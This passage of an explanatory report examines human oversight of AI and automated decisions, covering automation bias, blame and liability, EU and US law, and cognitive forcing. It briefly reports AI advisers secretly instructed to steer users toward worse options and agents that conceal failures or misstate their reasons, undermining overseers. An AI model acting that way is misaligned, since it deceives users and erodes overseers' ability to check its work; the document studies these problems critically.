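None of the agent's options was wrong, so analysts who followed it made no commission error. The usual measures of over-reliance don't apply either, because they require a known right answer. An analyst who knows little about farming and hears an honest argument for a reasonable method may have no good reason to spend another hour on the alternative. She might have followed a colleague just as readily, but the trial didn't test this because no group received the same advice from a person.

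But the options were not interchangeable for the board. The right choice depended on whether its members wanted more crop per hectare or more crop for the money. The analysts could have asked them, or at least shown how the answer changed with each definition. Most of them unknowingly let the coin decide. Being persuaded didn't show that they had found the better option, because they would have heard the best honest case for the other one if the coin had landed differently.

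Whether this is a failure depends on what the organisation wants from the expert. Most of these analysts provided a competent analysis quickly, but an organisation that treats an expert's signature as evidence that she weighed the important choices herself is often mistaken. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, warns that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgements its author barely considered. Checking the code would not reveal this, because the code may be correct.

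The problem grows when many people use the same model. If ten teams used it to evaluate the farming programme and all reached the same answer, the board might treat their answers as ten independent confirmations, even though the teams had mostly followed the same defaults. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, according to IT之家.

This is easier to call a failure when the agent's advice is bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday financial and emotional decisions. Some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote an option that was worse for the user. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, and at least three-quarters of their users still called them helpful.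 The analysts' agent argued honestly for reasonable options, but the analysts, like these users, didn't know that someone had told it which side to take.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the way developers build agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

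Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, accurate and necessary. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them, and its developers choose how they are shown to her. So she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The agent's account may also mislead her, since agents sometimes conceal failures or misstate the reasons for their actions.

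Like Bainbridge, they argue that she also loses skills she no longer uses, and add that a beginner may never learn them. Developers can unintentionally make this worse if they treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next model on it. This rewards whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, and gives the next model's users even less reason to look closely.

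The start of this argument has much better evidence than the rest. The data on approval prompts and silent defects fit the shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence that experts lose skills. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing silent defects. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and report no case in which anyone has observed all of it.

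They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This makes learning harder, but people may still be able to learn. Participants in the coding experiment improved within a single session once they saw their results.

### Setting limits and inspecting results

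One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people can oversee an agent without following every step, by setting limits before it starts and inspecting the result when it finishes. Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval, and letting it complete a unit of work so that a person can review related changes together. But they doubt that better tools will be enough if the reviewer is exhausted or lacks the expertise to judge the work.

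Limits set in advance, the anticipatory form of oversight, don't depend on anyone's attention later. The benefits office could give its agent a copy of the claims and no means of paying, refusing or writing to anyone. The agent then couldn't stop a claimant's income even if the manager approved all 60 prompts without reading them. But Anthropic calls isolating an agent this way safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

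Checking only the result is reasonable if mistakes are reversible and the person can test for them. It comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database or mailed a letter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". The silent defects are also hard to catch this way, because the person has to know which test would expose the error.

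Judgement calls need a different kind of inspection, because the finished report may contain no errors. In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic describes people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. In the farming trial, that division would have left the agent to define productivity, and that definition largely determined what the board would hear.

The manager of the benefits office could instead decide which comparison she wants before the agent starts. If she has no view, she could ask it to run the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices, which takes an agent little extra time. If the fraud model saves money in 15 of 16 versions, the choices hardly matter. If it saves money in only eight, the recommendation depends on them, and she can check which ones change the result before she signs.

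## Who is blamed when the person could not have prevented the error?

Once the manager of the benefits office signs the agent's report, she answers for everything in it, including choices she never saw. This makes her a liability holder, like the head of office whose name appears on refusals he has not read. Organisations need a liability holder partly because people harmed by a decision need someone to hold to account, and software can't pay damages or be dismissed. But the liability holder may have had little power to prevent the harm.

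### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can end up protecting the technology in a similar way, by absorbing the blame when it fails. Her argument has roughly three steps:

1. Many people share control of the system. Designers, managers and regulators settle most of what it does, and the operator acts within the limits they have set.
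2. The operator knows only part of what is happening, because the interface shows only part of it, and often has to take over in the middle of an emergency.
3. After an accident, the press and investigators concentrate on the last person who acted. The operator becomes the faulty part, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where misleading instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but chose not to shut down the reactor. Even so, within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

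Her other main case is the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly manually, without the software that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one pilot raised it. When the wings' angle to the air became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

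Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. French investigators cited the crew's actions as well as their training and the system's feedback, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish also blames the rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A badly designed handover therefore doesn't count as a malfunction, so officially only the pilot can have failed.

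The pilots' case is less clear-cut than the metaphor suggests. Elish accepts that they had enough time and information to recover, so some of the blame was fair. She argues that they received far more blame than their share of control justified, but she offers no way to measure blame or control.

People do not always blame the operator. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of the fault unless a patient complained of pain, and that the machine had clearly not worked as designed. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiries had established the manufacturer's fault. By contrast, within days of the Tempe crash, the local police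 chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the operator might face charges.

This comparison suggests that an operator who had a confusing warning may attract more blame than one who had no warning. But Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* (2022) gives some reason to expect the same pattern in ordinary workplaces. It concludes that when a system is far more capable than its user, managers and other outsiders may overestimate how much the user contributed. They may then blame the user for a bad outcome even though the user was right to trust the system.

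### Mock jurors and missed warnings

Legal liability is hard to study directly because most malpractice cases settle out of court and the rest take years. Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown University, and his colleagues therefore used invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in the trial of a radiologist who had missed something on a scan.

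*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two cases in which a radiologist missed a diagnosis. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. In both cases, participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

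Unlike Elish's operators, these radiologists had a correct warning and the power to act on it, so judging them more harshly isn't obviously unfair. But jurors know how the case ended, which the radiologist didn't know when she made her decision. Suppose the software flags 100 scans, of which 20 show a real bleed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses the 80 false flags but also dismisses one real bleed has used her judgement well, but the jury will hear only about the bleed she missed.

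Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told how often the AI is wrong. The same information could presumably hurt her if the AI rarely raised false alarms, because ignoring its warning would look more careless.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the way the radiologist worked matters. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it, and missed the bleed both times.

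| | One reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 142 | 140 |
| Sided with the patient | 106 (74.7%) | 74 (52.9%) |

The second reading didn't change the patient's outcome, but it reduced the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist by 22 percentage points. Jurors may have given her credit for looking twice, or for forming her own view before seeing the AI's result. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read the scan twice did both. It also doesn't show whether a second reading would protect her if the AI had missed the bleed too (AJMC, 2026). Even with two readings, more than half the jurors sided with the patient.

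Real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case, so these percentages don't predict how often radiologists would lose in court. The differences between versions are more informative, although discussion and expert testimony could shrink them.

### Does agreeing with AI protect a doctor?

A doctor's treatment may also look more reasonable if AI recommended it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted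 or rejected its advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI had recommended | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
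| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among Americans, for only the standard dose among the German public, and for only the non-standard dose among German physicians. Doctors who departed from both the AI's recommendation and standard care were rated lowest.

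Doctors who rejected unusual advice in favour of standard care did about as well as those who accepted it. AI advice therefore seems to put most pressure on doctors when it matches standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues consider this good news, because fear of being sued need not stop doctors from using AI. But a doctor with good reason to treat one patient differently may have to justify departing from both the guidelines and the software.

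The radiologists' incentive is easier to see with some arithmetic. Suppose a radiologist thinks a flag has probability *p* of being right. Let M be the harm from dismissing a true flag and F the cost of following up a false one. Following the flag is better on average if

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (M + F).

If a missed bleed harms the patient by 100 units and an unnecessary follow-up harms her by 5, through anxiety, discomfort and expense, following up is worthwhile for her when the flag has at least a 4.8% chance of being right. The radiologist may also count a missed bleed as 100, because she could be sued. But an unnecessary follow-up does the radiologist almost no harm, say 0.1, so she protects herself by following any flag with more than a 0.1% chance of being right. If she puts the chance at 2%, she has a personal reason to order a test that does the patient more harm than good on average.

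Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the same incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. If radiologists disagree with AI and are wrong, he says, "this will be used against you", and patients and the health system bear the cost of the extra tests. The opposite case, in which AI finds nothing and the radiologist has a faint suspicion, may be more dangerous because she knows jurors will probably judge her less harshly if she agrees with the AI and both turn out to be wrong.

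It is less certain that radiologists at work give in to this pressure. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, found that some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They reasoned that they could consult the patient's history and earlier images, which the software didn't use. These are the radiologists' own accounts, and people are often poor judges of what influences them. Fear of lawsuits may also be stronger in the United States than in Britain.

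### Can accountability improve checking?

The pressure to agree is a reason to change what people are held accountable for, but not necessarily to stop holding them accountable. In the experiments on automation bias described earlier, errors were more common among students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns of a similar "moral buffer", in which working through a machine makes people feel less responsible for the result.

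In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people they held accountable made fewer omission and commission errors while monitoring an automated system, according to Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Wilkins notes that most such experiments were short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts, and that the researcher was present as an authority figure, which is rare in real work. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a simulation without an authority figure in the room. Those who expected an interview afterwards played differently from those who didn't, but the study did not measure whether they followed wrong advice less often.

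Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 people and found that those with little accountability for checking AI output were more complacent and more prone to commission errors. Complex tasks and heavy workloads strengthened this effect.

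Professional pilots are a partial exception. In the flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Whom people answer to also matters. Wilkins cites a 1999 review which found that accountability worked best when people knew about it before deciding and did not know their audience. A caseworker usually knows her manager well, and if he dislikes overrides, she can satisfy him by agreeing with the software. Holding her accountable may then make automation bias worse. The mock-jury results suggest the same problem for radiologists, who can guess what a jury will think of someone who ignored a correct flag.

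Holding a caseworker accountable cannot help her catch a mistaken refusal if the office never shows her the bank's letter, and blaming her for the refusal does nothing for the next claimant.

### Dividing the liability

Liability often falls on the user by default. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020), which covers the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable, on the grounds that liability goes with the final decision. In 2025 Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors objected to this kind of reasoning in *JAMA Health Forum*. They argued that because people think of the user as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". In the research they reviewed, people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.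 Doctors are expected to reduce errors by relying on AI and also to know when to overrule it, a burden Myers calls "almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

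The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit from the shield. According to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, it also wants AI tools in health care to work at the direction of the treating physician. But the more control doctors keep, the weaker their case for protection when something goes wrong. A complete shield would also remove one reason for them to check the software's output. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

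One way to choose is to ask what each party could have done to prevent the harm.

| Who pays | What they can change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | How carefully she checks and when she overrides | She may agree with the machine to protect herself |
| The organisation using the system | Workload, thresholds, the evidence on the screen and the power to override | It may pass the blame to staff through discipline |
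| The developer | Training data, testing, warnings and published error rates | It can't fully control how customers use the product |

Suppose the benefits office refuses the honest claimant who scored 82. If the caseworker had the bank's letter and time to read it but ignored it, much of the responsibility is hers. If the office gave her 96 seconds and a screen without the letter, the office is mainly at fault. If the developer knew that its model often misjudged people who had just moved but didn't warn the office, the developer should bear a large share.

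Often all three will have contributed, and the claimant will struggle to prove how much each did. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes the same problem in medicine, where opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error. The law could spare the claimant from having to prove each share by letting her recover her whole loss from the office, which could then try to recover part of it from the developer. That would give the office a reason to provide its caseworkers with more time and better evidence. To recover anything from the developer, though, the office would probably need the kind of performance data that the AMA wants companies to disclose.

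## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Liability law mostly applies after a decision has harmed someone. Other laws set requirements in advance, and many depend on a few words about the person's role in the decision.

| Rule | Operative words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | In force since 2018 |
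| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively be overseen by natural persons" | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Adopted in 2025, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027 |
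| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Department policy since 2012, revised in 2023 |

### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

The GDPR governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to some automated decisions, with exceptions such as when a law authorises them. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the article applies only if a decision concerns an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Losing a benefit has such effects. A benefits office whose software refused claims by itself would therefore need one of the exceptions, but Article 22 would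 not apply if a caseworker decided each claim.

Under European regulators' guidance on "token" oversight, described earlier, the office can't avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker click "refuse" without opening the file, though a literal reading of the article would allow it. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office also holds that Article 22 applies to a decision that a person has merely "rubberstamped", according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

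The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. It argued that the banks took the decisions. But the referring German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

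If the benefits office bought its scores from an outside company and refused nearly everyone above 70, the company's scoring could therefore fall under Article 22 even though a caseworker signed every refusal. The position is less clear when the office runs the model itself, because the judges were worried about a gap between two organisations. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the ruling broadly in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, arguing that the test is whether the automated step was decisive, even if the person had full power to decide otherwise. That is hard to establish from refusal rates, because caseworkers who read every file will also refuse almost every flagged claim if the flags are usually right.

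The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. A draft compromise between member states appeared to drop that amendment, according to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and then had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

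### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products and places its strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public services. It divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable them "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

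This role differs from the one in Article 22. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, but they place Article 14's oversight on the loop. In the benefits office, a well-trained monitor who can pause the software might satisfy Article 14, but the refusals that go out while she watches are still solely automated. A caseworker who signs each refusal takes part in every decision but may be unable to oversee the system. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly conclude that an office can comply with both articles of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under Article 22.

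The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who gets a benefit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If neither changed its model's design significantly, the benefits office could run its existing fraud model until August 2030 before Article 14 applied, while a private lender with an equally old model might never have to comply.

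The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to help them develop that understanding. An office whose caseworkers misread the score after a training course is therefore less likely to be in breach.

### Two attempts to define involvement

The UK has kept the idea of a solely automated decision but written the regulators' view of it into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines such a decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify.

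The Act also now allows organisations to take most significant decisions without human involvement, provided they inform those affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British office could therefore often remove its caseworker lawfully, provided it gave claimants these safeguards.

California's regulations are more specific. They apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision, for example about a job or a loan, without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

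- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Without such a person, the business must generally tell people about the technology before using it, explain its use on request, and let them opt out or appeal to a human. The regulations cover businesses, so they would not apply to a public benefits office.

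An approver who signs hundreds of refusals unread would fail California's second condition. One who can only sign a refusal or leave it unsigned would probably fail the third, because she can't replace the refusal with a payment. Chiodo and colleagues criticise both Article 22 and Article 14 for ignoring such differences. But California's conditions concern what the reviewer knows, does and may decide, not how many errors she catches. A reviewer who studies every file but always defers to the score would seem to meet all three, even though her sign-off is decorative in the sense used here.

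### Judgment or control over weapons

The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The United States told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, since the right level varies between weapons and situations. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a defensive system, without approving each target. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress.

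Campaigners and many governments want international law to require *meaningful human control* instead, a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. They generally mean that people must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to control individual attacks. Green points out that the phrase has wide support but no agreed meaning.

The Patriot batteries in Iraq show why the difference between "appropriate judgment" and "meaningful control" matters. A commander who expected a missile attack and set a battery to run largely automatically had arguably exercised appropriate judgment. The crew could veto a launch, but they had so little information about the target that few advocates of meaningful control would consider the veto sufficient. But a strict requirement to assess every target could leave a base defenceless against many missiles at once.

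### Adding a person to avoid the rule

If a law applies only when no person is properly involved, an organisation can escape it by involving one. Green warns that Article 22 may therefore encourage organisations to add superficial oversight.

New York City's hiring law similarly lets employers avoid its requirements by limiting how they use a tool's score. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

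If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and a CV 30%, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the law seems to stop applying, although the score may still decide many close cases. An employer that tells its recruiters to use their own judgement may not need to state any weights, and an outsider can't easily check how heavily the recruiters rely on the score.

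For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) studied compliance with the law by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that a person made the decision. Because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, an investigator who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

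The AI Act has a comparable exception. A provider can classify its own system as not high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead people to let a supporting tool make the decision, and that nobody has to verify the provider's classification before the system goes on sale. The Act narrows the exception by treating systems in these fields as high-risk whenever they profile people. A model that scores claimants for fraud would therefore probably not qualify, but software that checks a completed decision for inconsistencies might.

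### Green's two objections

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for meaningful oversight. None required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using it.

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies that ask for meaningful oversight suggest three conditions for it, and Green finds little evidence for any of them. The first is that reviewers are free to disagree with the algorithm, but when officials and members of the public override algorithms, they tend to make the decisions worse. The second is that reviewers understand the system, but explanations often make people trust wrong advice more. The third is that reviewers weigh all the evidence independently,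 but automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the algorithm's advice.

This is too sweeping as a claim about people in general. Green acknowledges that staff at the child-abuse hotline overrode many errors, and some later evidence is more favourable. In the experiments pooled in 2024, people working with AI did better than either alone on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. But those results also support Green's narrower point that lawmakers can't assume oversight will work in a particular setting without evidence from that setting.

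The second objection is that requiring oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's doubts about its accuracy.

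Oversight can also divert blame from the people who chose the tool. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't decided to buy the system.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify in writing its choice of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions before using it. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software was. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual discretion the decision needs.

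| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, using the algorithm only if tests show that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only if tests show that it helps | People decide alone |

In the benefits office, an algorithm might decide whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit, but not whether she had a good reason for leaving her job. If the office wanted people and software to work together, it would first need experiments showing that the combination improved decisions. Green suggests running them with members of the public first, because such studies are quick, and then with staff. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already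 requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

Waiting for proof can also lead to more wrong decisions. If caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong by themselves and would get 5% wrong with the model, they make 300 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 claims they decide while the office runs its tests. Public approval doesn't guarantee quality either, since a council can vote for a poor tool. Green's critique is about people who judge individual decisions, so it applies much less to monitors or auditors who look for patterns across many of them.

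### Can a law forbid a bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they see several problems with how it does so.

Only the provider has an explicit duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias. That duty is partly misplaced, because the provider controls the screen and the instructions but the deployer controls other likely causes, such as workload and training. A software company might warn caseworkers about over-reliance while their managers give them too many files to read. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty for the causes they control.

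The Act also requires awareness of automation bias rather than fewer errors. Providers may read this as requiring only a notice, even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider can't know if it is without checking whether its measures work.

The Act doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice. A provider worried about fines might therefore design its system to encourage overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate such mistakes to keep people in charge. But a claimant who loses her income because a caseworker wrongly overruled the software is as badly off as one who loses it through a software error.

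The hardest problem is proving that a reviewer deferred to the system. Suppose a caseworker refuses the honest claimant who scored 82, despite the bank's letter in the file. She may have deferred to the score, misread the letter or suspected a forgery. It is rarely possible to tell which from one decision, and recreating her working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could examine the records for signs of inattention, such as very short intervals between decisions.

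Sometimes the parties can't agree which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from research on hiring software. The provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. That misses the provider's target, but the employer may consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't make such a ratio decisive. A recruiter who accepts the list may therefore have deferred to the software or made a defensible judgement.

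These difficulties mostly concern what one reviewer was thinking, and an organisation's conduct is much easier to check. An inspector can ask whether the caseworker could change the result, what training she had, how many files her manager expected her to decide each day, and whether her screen showed the bank's letter. Article 26 already provides some of these questions. If she had 96 seconds for a file that takes six minutes to read, the office has failed to support her, whether or not anyone can prove that she was biased.

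Crootof and colleagues favour this approach more generally. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of merely adding a person, and they cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples.

But caseworkers can have time, training and authority and still approve nearly every wrong refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system. A cheaper alternative would be a checklist of the known causes of automation bias and their remedies, which the standards would require organisations to keep up to date with research.

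Such tests need cases with a known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a court's judgment can't be checked against an outside answer, only reviewed through another legal procedure such as an appeal. An inspector could check whether a judge had the time and evidence to depart from a risk score, but would have no agreed list of cases where the judge should have departed from it.

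## Which changes make human review more effective?

Researchers have tested only some of the remedies for automation bias. Most trials have changed what reviewers see on their screens or when they see it. An organisation can also change the reviewer's job, for example by assigning fewer files or adding a colleague who decides separately, but the evidence for those changes is mostly indirect.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

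Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes people think for themselves instead of just accepting advice. Usually, the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the machine's. She can then compare the two, and is less likely to read the file looking for reasons to accept the machine's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

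| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. They also seem to have rejected more good suggestions, so their overall accuracy barely changed. According to Romeo and Conti, participants liked and trusted the forcing designs less because they took more effort to use.

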